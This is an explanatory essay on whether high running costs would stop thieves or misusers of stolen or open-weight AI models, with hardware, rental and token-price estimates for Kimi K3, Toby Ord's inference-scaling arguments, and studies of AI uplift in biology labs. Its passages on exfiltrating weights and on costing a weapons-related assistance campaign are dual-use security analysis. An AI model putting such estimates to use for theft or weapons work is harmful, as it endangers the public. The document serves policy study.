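# Whether high running costs would keep stolen or open AI models from being misused

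## What does it take to run a model whose weights you hold?

The running cost of an AI model is what its holder pays for hardware, electricity or rented computing to get output from it after training. For the largest models, the equipment alone can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. One view in AI security is that this expense is a safeguard, because a thief, terrorist group or small state that obtained a powerful model might be unable to afford to do much with it. Whether that view is right affects how heavily developers should guard their models against theft and whether they should publish them.

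A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed. Running the trained model to get output is called inference. The computer splits the incoming text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and uses the weights in a long calculation that produces one new token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next, so a thousand-word answer takes about 1,300 rounds. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token for both input and output.

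Most people use a model through its developer's servers, so the developer can refuse a request, keep logs or close an account. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model themselves, and the developer can't switch that copy off.

People can get a model's weights through theft or open release. The thief may be an intruder in the developer's network or an employee with access. The file's size is only a modest obstacle. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes (trillion bytes), which fits on a single 2-terabyte drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about three and a half hours. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) gives permission "free of charge, to any person" who obtains a copy.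 A model released on such terms is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.

A stolen model is likely to be harder to run than an open-weight one, though. Moonshot published K3 with the code to run it, and the team behind vLLM, a free program for running language models, had a version that could run K3 ready the same day. Someone who steals a company's private model may get the weights without the software the company wrote to run them. Businesses also host open-weight models for a fee, and NVIDIA (2026), the chip maker, has offered trial access to K3 on its own site since August 20. A user of an open-weight model may therefore not need to find any hardware, while a thief has to buy, rent or borrow some.

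### Three costs that go by one name

When people call a model "expensive to run" they may have any of three prices in mind.

Minimum hardware is the least equipment that can run the model at all, however slowly. With anything less, the weights are unusable. Cost per task is the expense of having the model finish one piece of work, once it is running. Cost at scale is the expense of running many copies at once, or one copy continuously on a very large workload.

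These costs can differ by several orders of magnitude for the same model, so an argument about one doesn't carry over to the others. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year serving a model to the public, but we can infer very little from that about what one person would have to pay to ask it one question.

### Memory and computation

Two rules of thumb do most of the work here:

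> memory ≈ total parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory
>
> computation per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The factor of two is there because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Total and active parameters differ in models with a design called a mixture of experts, which most of the largest open-weight models now use. Nearly all of such a model's weights are in separate blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The rest must still be in memory because the router may select them for the next token.

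K3 is a good example because it is very large and fully documented, and it was close to the best models of its month. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 580 models, behind two private models from Anthropic and OpenAI and well ahead of any other open model. Moonshot now has a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) covers. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their models' parameter counts, so K3 also has to stand in for those models, and we don't know how well it represents them.

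The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Each layer but one has 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 per token. Moonshot trained the model to work with weights of 4 bits, or half a byte, where 16 bits is the traditional format. (Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation.) So:

> weights: 2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes ≈ 1.4 terabytes
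>
> computation: 2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token

Published figures for the file size disagree with this and with each other, and the errors carry over into hardware estimates. The file listing of Moonshot AI's release totals 1.56 terabytes, and that is the figure to use. It is 0.16 terabytes more than 4 bits per parameter would give, because not everything is stored in 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* shows from the model's configuration file that the experts the router chooses among are in the 4-bit format, but the attention layers, the shared experts that handle every token, the image-reading part and some smaller pieces are not. From the dimensions given there, the 4-bit experts have about 2.72 trillion parameters. The format adds one 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 4.25 bits and these experts take up 1.45 terabytes. The remaining parameters,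 a little under 60 billion, take up another 0.11 terabytes at 16 bits each, which brings the total to 1.56.

Most of the larger figures in circulation come from people who assumed a whole byte per parameter. One hardware guide listed the file at about 2.8 terabytes. After another user pointed this out in a discussion on Moonshot AI's repository, the guide's writer said they had used the wrong number of bytes per parameter and corrected the size to 1.56 terabytes. In another thread there, the same assumption led to an estimate of 35 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, at $875,000 to $1.4 million. The actual file fits on about 20.

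Kimi K3 has two release dates because Moonshot AI released it in two stages. On July 16, the company opened the model to customers on its own servers and promised in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by July 27. It published the weights and the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), on July 27. NVIDIA's page confuses the two releases by giving July 16 for the download as well. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* (2026) puts the upload on the evening of July 26 in the United States, when it was already July 27 in Beijing.

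Working memory is harder to put in one number because it depends on use. While a model writes, the computer stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. This takes relatively little memory in K3 because 69 of its 93 layers store a summary of fixed size and only 24 store data that grows with the text, but the total still adds up over many users. A user who ran K3 on sixteen NVIDIA H200 chips and posted the measurements on Moonshot AI's repository found that the weights took up 102.75 of each chip's 141 gigabytes. After the program's other reserves, about 8 gigabytes per chip remained for conversations, enough for about 309,000 tokens in all. That is ample for one person asking ordinary questions, but less than a third of the million tokens K3 can in principle process at once.

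### Eight chips or sixty-four

AI chips have their own fast memory, and the model has to fit into the combined memory of the chips that run it. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes. Eight of them, the usual number in one server, have 2,304 gigabytes, which is enough for 1,560 gigabytes of weights and a fair amount of working memory. The previous generation, the B200, has 192 gigabytes, so eight of them have 1,536 gigabytes, 24 too few to hold the weights.

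This matches what people who run the model report. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s or eight MI355Xs, AMD's equivalent chip. It says the model "can barely fit" in one B300 server and needs at least sixteen chips if they are B200s. NVIDIA tested K3 on eight GB300s, a closely related chip, and the Hugging Face overview of a converted version lists eight B300s as the test hardware. So a single server can run the model. Clever use of slower and cheaper machines can reduce the minimum hardware further.

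Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators (another word for such chips) with very fast links between them. The reason it gives is efficiency, since the model costs less per token to run when more chips share the work. The recommendation therefore doesn't show that K3 is out of reach for small groups. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a deployment guide, also gives eight chips as the minimum and several servers for "real production traffic".

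The gap comes from the time chips spend reading memory. To produce one token, they must read every active weight, which for K3 means about 137 gigabytes, counting the 4-bit and 16-bit parts separately. Each B300 can read 8 terabytes a second, so a server with eight of them can go through the active weights at most about 470 times a second. The British retailer Scan lists 72 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for such a server on its page *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System*. At 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, that would be enough for some 350,000 tokens a second. Nobody reaches that peak in practice, but a server working for one user still leaves nearly all of its arithmetic capacity idle while it waits for weights to arrive from memory.

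The remedy is to serve many users in the same pass, so that each weight read from memory is used for many tokens. A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of users for this. If each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, a batch of 56 tokens gives each expert only one token on average, and it takes 560 to give each one ten. Every conversation also needs working memory, and a server has limited room for it when the weights already fill most of the memory. Spreading the experts over 64 chips leaves each chip with a smaller share of the weights and far more space for conversations.

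Measurements support this, at least in direction. On the sixteen H200s, a single request ran at 16.8 tokens a second. With 54 requests at once, they produced 147 tokens a second in total, so each token cost about a ninth as much, and throughput was still rising when the test stopped. The H200 is slower because it has no circuitry for K3's 4-bit format. On sixteen GB300s, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user, or 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small helper model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass.

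Even at the slowest of these speeds, 16.8 tokens a second, a machine that runs around the clock produces about 1.45 million tokens a day, or roughly a million words. That is too slow for a commercial service, but someone using the model as a research assistant would get more text than they could read.

Getting the model running also took some skill, but not much. The H200 user first tried vLLM, but a fault made the weights take up too much memory. The user then switched to SGLang, another free program, fixed two configuration problems and had the model answering 13 minutes after a cold start. The published report includes the scripts. For an open-weight model, this kind of know-how spreads within days.

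### Current prices

Buying the hardware is the simplest case. Scan lists an eight-chip B300 server at £539,999.99, on pre-order with no delivery date. In the United States, Exxact has offered one configured at $413,237 before tax and shipping, though that price is undated and may well be old. Electricity adds little by comparison. NVIDIA says the server draws about 14 kilowatts, so running it continuously would cost about $18,000 a year at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

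Renting avoids the outlay. Thunder Compute (2026), itself a seller of computing time, collected the public on-demand prices for one B300 chip in October. Multiplied up to a server of eight, with 730 hours to the month, they look like this:

| Provider | One chip, per hour | Eight chips, per hour | Eight chips, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | $7.10 | $56.80 | $41,500 |
| Runpod | $8.99 | $71.92 | $52,500 |
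| Nebius | $9.50 | $76.00 | $55,500 |
| Oracle | $15.00 | $120.00 | $87,600 |
| Amazon (AWS) | $17.80 | $142.40 | $104,000 |

These figures are consistent with other quotes. *B300 Rental Cost in 2026* (Narahari, 2026) uses an August market median of $8.31 per chip-hour, and DataPacket's page *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a whole server from $40,228 a month. Ten months' rent at DataPacket's rate would pay for the Exxact machine.

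The hardware to run K3 costs roughly half a million dollars to buy, or $60 to $140 an hour to rent. Many more people can afford to rent, and for a short project the rental price is the relevant one. At the median rate, 48 hours costs about $3,200. This assumes that a provider has a server free, which was often untrue in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* likens searching for a cluster to trying to buy drugs. A renter also has to pass any checks the provider makes on its customers, which may worry a buyer of hosted tokens and a thief with a stolen model for different reasons.

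The third way to pay is by the token. On its own service, Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Input that the servers have recently processed and stored costs $0.30 per million, which matters a good deal for software agents because they resend the growing record of their work at every step. A 200-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs about a cent and a half.

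A private operator cannot match Moonshot's price without many users at once. vLLM's sixteen GB300s would cost $133 an hour at the median B300 rate, a rough stand-in for their own price. A single user generating 118 tokens a second would pay about $310 per million output tokens, or $100 with speculative decoding, which is seven to twenty times Moonshot's price. Someone renting one eight-chip server would have to keep it producing about 1,200 tokens a second to break even with the hosted service. Running a model secretly and alone is therefore much more expensive, but the cost per task is still small. A long task of 100,000 output tokens costs $1.50 from Moonshot and $10 to $31 on the private machine, once the machine is available.

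The cost of a task also depends on how much computation the model uses for it, which can vary widely with the same weights. Getting better results by using more computation per task, without changing the model, is called inference scaling. K3 always reasons in writing before it answers, and the customer pays for that reasoning as output; a setting with the levels low, high and max controls how much it reasons. A user can also let the model work as an agent for hours or days, or have it try the same problem many times and keep the best attempt. Moonshot reports one run in which K3 spent 48 hours designing a small chip without help. The company gives no token count, but a model that wrote continuously at 118 tokens a second for 48 hours would produce about 20 million tokens, which would cost about $300 as output at the hosted price. Twenty such attempts would cost about $6,000, plus the input.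 A task on K3 can therefore cost anywhere from a cent or two to thousands of dollars, so any estimate of the cost of running the model has to specify the task and how well the model must do it.

Running a model continuously at scale would cost millions of dollars a year. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would rent for about $4.7 million a year at the median rate. A thousand copies of K3, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce about 1.6 trillion tokens a year, which would cost $24 million at Moonshot's output price. At that size, computing power may be a tighter limit than money. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that Moonshot itself ran short of computing power after K3's launch and had to stop taking new subscribers.

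## Why would a high running cost prevent misuse?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which like Kimi K3 works through a problem in writing before it answers. When allowed to reason at length, it scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid online worker scores 75%. At its most expensive setting, each puzzle cost about $3,000. If the best future models cost this much to run, most criminals could not afford to use them, even if they had the weights.

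*Scaling inference*, a forum post from January 2025, is an early statement of that idea. Its writer considered what would follow if the first human-level models cost as much to run as o3. A terrorist group that stole one would lack the money or equipment "to elicit much model output". At $3,000 a task, $100,000 pays for 33 tasks. A state could afford more, but after stealing a rival's model it would still have to compete with the rival on chips and electricity. The writer also expected less trouble from what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which many parties can each take a dangerous step alone, so the most reckless one decides for everyone. If fewer parties can run a model at full strength, it is less likely that one of them will be reckless.

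The post also warns that models that get their ability from long reasoning may be easier to steal, because they can have fewer parameters, and so smaller files, than models that get the same ability from size. One proposed defence is to cap how much data can leave a data centre, but smaller weights require a lower cap. The post therefore predicts that models will become easier to steal but harder to exploit. Its writer thought the shift was "weakly positive for AI safety" overall, but admitted to having written the post quickly.

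This argument had two clear weaknesses from the start. According to the post itself, inference costs fall about tenfold a year, so a $3,000 task would cost $30 two years later. One commenter also accepted that the expense might stop a terrorist group, but had always been worried about AI companies and major governments, which can afford it.

### What a thief saves and what a thief still pays

The fullest version of the argument is in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published in February 2025 by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025) discusses reports that AI companies were getting only modest gains from larger runs of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. He considers what stolen weights would be worth if training stayed at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and further progress came from using 100 times as much computation for each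 answer.

Stealing a GPT-4-level model would save the thief only the cost of training it. That saving was shrinking, because better methods and chips were making such a model about four times cheaper to train each year. The thief would still have to pay for the computing behind every answer. At the scale of a leading AI company, running the model would cost far more than training it had.

Ord applied the same reasoning to open-weight models. When a developer publishes a model, everyone who downloads it benefits from the computation the developer paid for during training, but they must pay for the computation needed to run it. A model that needs a lot of computation to run is therefore less useful to the people who download it, and less dangerous if they misuse it, than an equally capable model that needs little.

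An appendix to the paper has a formula that makes this clearer. Leaving out constant factors, the computation that a model uses over its lifetime is

> C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of times people use the model and I the number of tokens it produces each time. Post-training is the later stage, in which developers refine the model, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. Ord's rough values for a GPT-4-level model are N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 1,000. With these, use overtakes pre-training after about ten billion answers.

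Someone who steals or downloads the weights avoids the costs in the first two terms and pays only dNI. A hundredfold increase in I multiplies that person's bill by 100, but the bill also depends on d, the number of tasks. Ord points out that a developer who wanted only one answer could let the model write trillions of tokens before the expense became significant compared with the cost of training. A thief has no training bill to compare it with. At K3's hosted price, a trillion output tokens would cost $15 million, which a large developer could easily afford but most criminals could not.

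The extra computation also limits how many copies can run at once. A company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that there would be enough for "millions" of copies. If each copy needs 100 times as much computation, chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000 at the same speed, or all million at a hundredth of the speed. Similarly, a thief whose hardware could have run 200 copies can run only two. That would ruin a plan that needs hundreds of copies but make little difference to someone who needs one.

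Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace. That would give businesses a reason to keep employing people, but it would be less of a deterrent to a terrorist group, which may be unable to hire a skilled weapons scientist at any wage.

### How much training is extra inference worth?

To compare the two kinds of spending, Ord offered a rule of thumb:

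> effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A hundredfold increase in inference is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If each is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training computation, the increase should improve a model about as much as 25 times the training computation (10^(0.7 × 2) ≈ 25). Developers increased pre-training computation about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, so a factor of 25 equals two years of growth.

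The 0.7 is approximate. The studies behind it suggest that increasing inference tenfold is equivalent to increasing pre-training by 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude, so the hundredfold increase could be equivalent to 10 to 100 times the pre-training.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checks the rule against published test results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the others. These token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which implies a coefficient of 0.86, within Ord's range. Ruiloba Portilla instead gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match Ord's 0.7 almost exactly. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation, since models with less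 training tend to be smaller and use less computation per token.

The same data show that the rule has limits, since scores level off after a certain number of tokens and models with more training did better at every inference budget. Ord had warned of such plateaus in February. A GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference might be unable to make good use of most of it.

### The October revision

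Eight months later, Ord published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London. Ord now says that more inference at the time of use would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights and "somewhat" reduce the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The February version made these claims without "somewhat". Ord also moves the imagined plateau in training to the level of GPT-5, and replaces the 0.7 formula with the claim that ten times the inference can be worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training, with gains often levelling off after a few orders of magnitude.

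The most important change is a new paragraph about people who don't need to run a model at scale. Ord's example is someone seeking information that would help them get chemical or biological weapons. Such a person needs very good performance on a small number of tasks and can spend heavily on each one. If that spending improves performance, weaker models that would otherwise have fallen short become good enough. Inference scaling therefore makes stolen and open weights more dangerous in this person's hands.

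Ord had already described the mechanism in February, in a passage on laws that regulate models by their training computation. That version mentions someone using 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks and reaching the level of "a new tier of model", but it doesn't connect this with theft. Others had started from the danger of misuse. *Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, a forum post written after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, warned that rogue actors might use the next generation of open-weight models to cause a major incident.

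Ord's formula supports both conclusions because it relates the performance on a task to the spending on that task. The number of tasks isn't in it. Suppose that some harmful task takes the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and that the best model someone can get had 10²⁵. It is one order of magnitude short, so it needs 1/0.7 = 1.43 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 27 times as much. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations needs about 720 times as much. If an ordinary attempt takes 100,000 output tokens, which cost $1.50 at K3's hosted price, the bills are:

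| Number of tasks | Ordinary effort | 27 times the effort | 720 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $40 | $1,080 |
| 50 | $75 | $2,000 | $54,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.5 million | $40 million | $1.1 billion |

Extra inference can make up for a model having had only a tenth of the necessary training. This costs about as much as a laptop for fifty tasks, but the cost is a serious obstacle for anyone who needs to run a million.

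These figures are illustrative. They use one price per token for every model, which probably overstates the cost of the weaker ones. They also assume that using more tokens keeps improving the results, which may not hold at 720 times the usual amount. Ord expects extra tokens to help most where a solution can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, or where a task has many steps. Weaker models may also benefit less from them on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model's. On another test, the smaller model gained more. A large budget can therefore sometimes make a weak model an adequate substitute for a strong one, but not reliably.

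### The argument in four premises

Neither Ord nor the writer of the forum post claims that expense makes theft harmless. Both say that it lowers the risk. To get from there to the view that high running costs would keep a given actor from misusing a model, four things have to be true:

1. **The dangerous ability comes from inference at the time of use, and not from training.** The model must fall short of the harmful task when it runs at ordinary effort. It must also be impossible, or at least not worth the developer's while, to train the missing ability into the weights.
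2. **The harmful use needs a lot of output.** The bill is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks, so an expensive task may still be affordable if a few are enough. Weapons development is the usual counterexample.
3. **The actor is poor.** This means poor in relation to the bill. In the example above, $54,000 would stop many individuals and no government. An actor with money also has to find someone who will sell or rent them the hardware.
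4. **The actor can't avoid the cost or wait for it to fall.** There must be no stolen cloud account to run the model on and no smaller model that does nearly as well. The price must also stay high for as long as the ability is dangerous.

All four conditions have to hold for the same actor and the same use. A model might be too expensive for a gang that wants to defraud a million people but affordable for one chemist, so whether its running cost prevents misuse depends on who is using it and for what. The amount of output also has to be judged against the actor's budget, which must cover the cost of producing it.

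### Does the ability come from training or from use?

The premise about where models get their ability is a claim about how companies build them, and there is a fair amount of evidence on it.

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which the user of the finished model pays for, from inference during training, which the developer pays for. During training, the developer has a model reason at great length about many problems, keeps the best results and trains a new model on them. The new model can then produce answers of similar quality with less reasoning. Anyone who steals its weights benefits from the reasoning the developer paid for, so security matters more than before.

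Training put a great deal of skill into the weights of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, but most of its advantage over humans still depended on computation during the game. Its network suggested moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. After many rounds of this, the network without search played at about the level of a human professional, with a rating of 3,055. With search, the rating was 5,185, far above any human.

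The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised this point in the comments on *Scaling inference*. Gwern thought OpenAI mainly used a model like o1, the predecessor of o3, to generate training data for the next model, and that the public would mostly see cheaper models that had learned from the expensive ones. Ord is more cautious about the full cycle of repeated improvement in his October version. He mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 on the output of o1, but notes that no company was known to have repeated AlphaGo Zero's success with language models.

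For the first reasoning models, most of the measured gain came from longer reasoning each time the model was used. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model that it was probably built on. Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and used this to estimate its score with only as many tokens as the older model used. Any improvement at that length came from training, and the rest came from longer reasoning. On a set of hard mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points and longer reasoning added 28, or 82% of the total. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to assume which older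 model was the starting point.

Higher spending on inference explains a smaller share of progress when more models are compared. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running dozens of models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference. Spending explained much less of the progress on AIME problems and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The AIME result differs from Ord's 92% because the two analyses measure different things. Ord counted tokens within one pair of models, while Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars over a period when the price of a token was falling, so later models could write more without costing proportionately more. Dollars are the better guide to what a thief could afford. Even in dollars, the cost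 of running the best models of the day rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, partly because the models were larger and partly because they reasoned more.

Some of that rise may only mean that people were giving models bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from February 2026, proposes measuring the cost of AI work as a fraction of what a person would charge for it. If a model does a job ten times as long and uses ten times the tokens, that fraction stays the same, and the model isn't relying on unusually heavy inference. The post's writer suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but the post's curves use made-up data to illustrate the idea. The distinction also matters less to a thief, who must pay the full cost whatever a human would have charged. But if the writer is right, small jobs were probably not becoming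 more expensive.

Tests from 2026 indicate that training and inference compute both improve a model's performance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same large token budgets on five tests. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the test, which is 10 to 1,000 times what evaluators usually allow. The extra tokens raised scores substantially on several tests. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones with the same budget, so inference compute was not the only source of improvement. Even the largest budget, 30 million tokens, would cost $450 at K3's price for output, and less if many of the tokens were input.

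Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay of Ord's, gives a plausible account of how the two fit together. Training on problems with checkable answers lets a model do tasks that it couldn't have done before with any amount of inference. Those tasks tend to need long reasoning at first, which makes them expensive, but later training shortens the reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini took about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. A thief who waited those eight months and stole GPT-5.2 instead of o4-mini would have needed nearly 90% fewer tokens to get the same result.

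## How much AI output would a biological or chemical weapons project need?

The main objection to the cost argument is that a weapons project would need only a little of a model's output. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this objection. It accepted that few people had the skill and computing power to run the best models, but noted that running a trained model on a small scale takes far less computation than training it. Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, had cost an estimated $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train. Running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word prompt, so even at 6 cents, the lower training estimate would have paid for about 28 million prompts. Anyone could rent the two chips it needed for about $4 an hour.

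Seger and colleagues agreed that running a model on a very large scale is expensive, but thought that some serious misuse might take only a few answers. They gave the example of someone who needs to find one critical vulnerability to disrupt infrastructure. They also listed biological and chemical weapons as possible misuses, but did not estimate how much output such a project would need.

Three years later, 1,000 tokens of output from Kimi K3 cost 1.5 cents on Moonshot AI's service, which is within the 2023 range even though K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B. Renting a dedicated server for K3 costs about $66 an hour at the median rate, 17 times the 2023 price. The objection is therefore still as strong for an open-weight model that businesses host, but somewhat weaker for a stolen one.

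### The price of eight weeks of advice

If one person sent K3 100 messages a day for eight weeks and got 1,000 tokens back each time, they would send 5,600 messages and receive 5.6 million output tokens. At $15 per million, those tokens would cost $84.

Input adds to this cost because the model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If each message is 200 tokens long and the person starts a new conversation after every 20 messages, the model reads about 65 million tokens over the eight weeks. This input costs $195 at Moonshot's full price, or about $23 if the servers have stored the earlier part of each conversation. The total is between $107 and $279. If K3's written reasoning were four times as long as its answers, it would add another $336.

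A more capable model would cost more, but not enough to matter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same eight weeks would cost at most $744, again not counting any reasoning. This figure only indicates what output from such a model is worth, because Fable has safeguards against biological misuse and only approved organisations can use Mythos.

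The bill is much larger for someone who has to rent a server, because the owner charges by the hour whether or not the model is writing:

| How the person runs the model | Cost of eight weeks |
|---|---|
| K3 on Moonshot's service, output only | $84 |
| K3 on Moonshot's service, with input | $107 to $279 |
| A model at Anthropic's prices, with input | up to $744 |
| K3 on a rented eight-chip server, eight hours a day | about $30,000 |
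| K3 on a rented eight-chip server, day and night | about $89,000 |

Most of that rent pays for time when the chips are idle. The model could write all 5.6 million tokens in 13 hours at 118 tokens a second, the speed vLLM measured for one user on sixteen similar chips. Someone who prepared the questions in advance and rented the sixteen chips for only those 13 hours would pay about $1,700.

Someone with a private server also pays the same rent however heavily they use it. In the earlier example of Ord's rule, a model one step too weak needed 27 times the usual output to make up the difference. Here that would be about 150 million tokens, which a server running day and night at a third of the measured speed could produce in eight weeks.

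The prices behind these figures are real, but the number and length of the messages are assumptions, and a real project might need many more or far fewer. Studies in which people tried to do biology with a model's help give some idea of which is more likely.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest such study in a physical laboratory took place at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled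 the work of producing a virus, with harmless materials and no human guidance.

Access to the models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. An analysis of all the tasks together, which wasn't planned in advance, estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

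So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, people with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also recorded how much people used the models, which few such studies do. The novice participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the whole trial. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $21 at K3's output price. The estimate above, 5.6 million tokens, is four times that amount.

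Novices who used the models more were not clearly more successful. The researchers could check this only for growing cells, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, the result does not suggest that novices failed for lack of output, since they could have had as much as they wanted for free.

### Why the novices failed

The result surprised people because models had done so well on written tests. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the novices with models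 would complete the core tasks.

One explanation is that text can't teach manual skills. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But this seems to be only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, an American research institute, to re-examine the trial's conversations and notebooks. They looked at how people chose the right components for one of the core tasks, a step that could be done entirely at a computer.

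In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who had requested materials had asked for the right ones, but many of them had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a combination that could not have worked and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That rate may overstate how much a workable plan helps a novice, since people who plan well may also be more careful in the laboratory. It still suggests that bad advice held many of them back. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

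Models have helped more clearly with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of such tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for a task. In that study, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares this result with Active Site's and concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

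The only evidence on how much a given amount of AI help would raise the danger is opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if someone repeated the Active Site trial and found a fivefold improvement. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

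### Trials with trained biologists

Novices using chatbots may also be the wrong people to study. The review notes that models can help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, and help people who already know the field work faster and more broadly. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Trained scientists need less explanation than novices and are better at spotting wrong answers.

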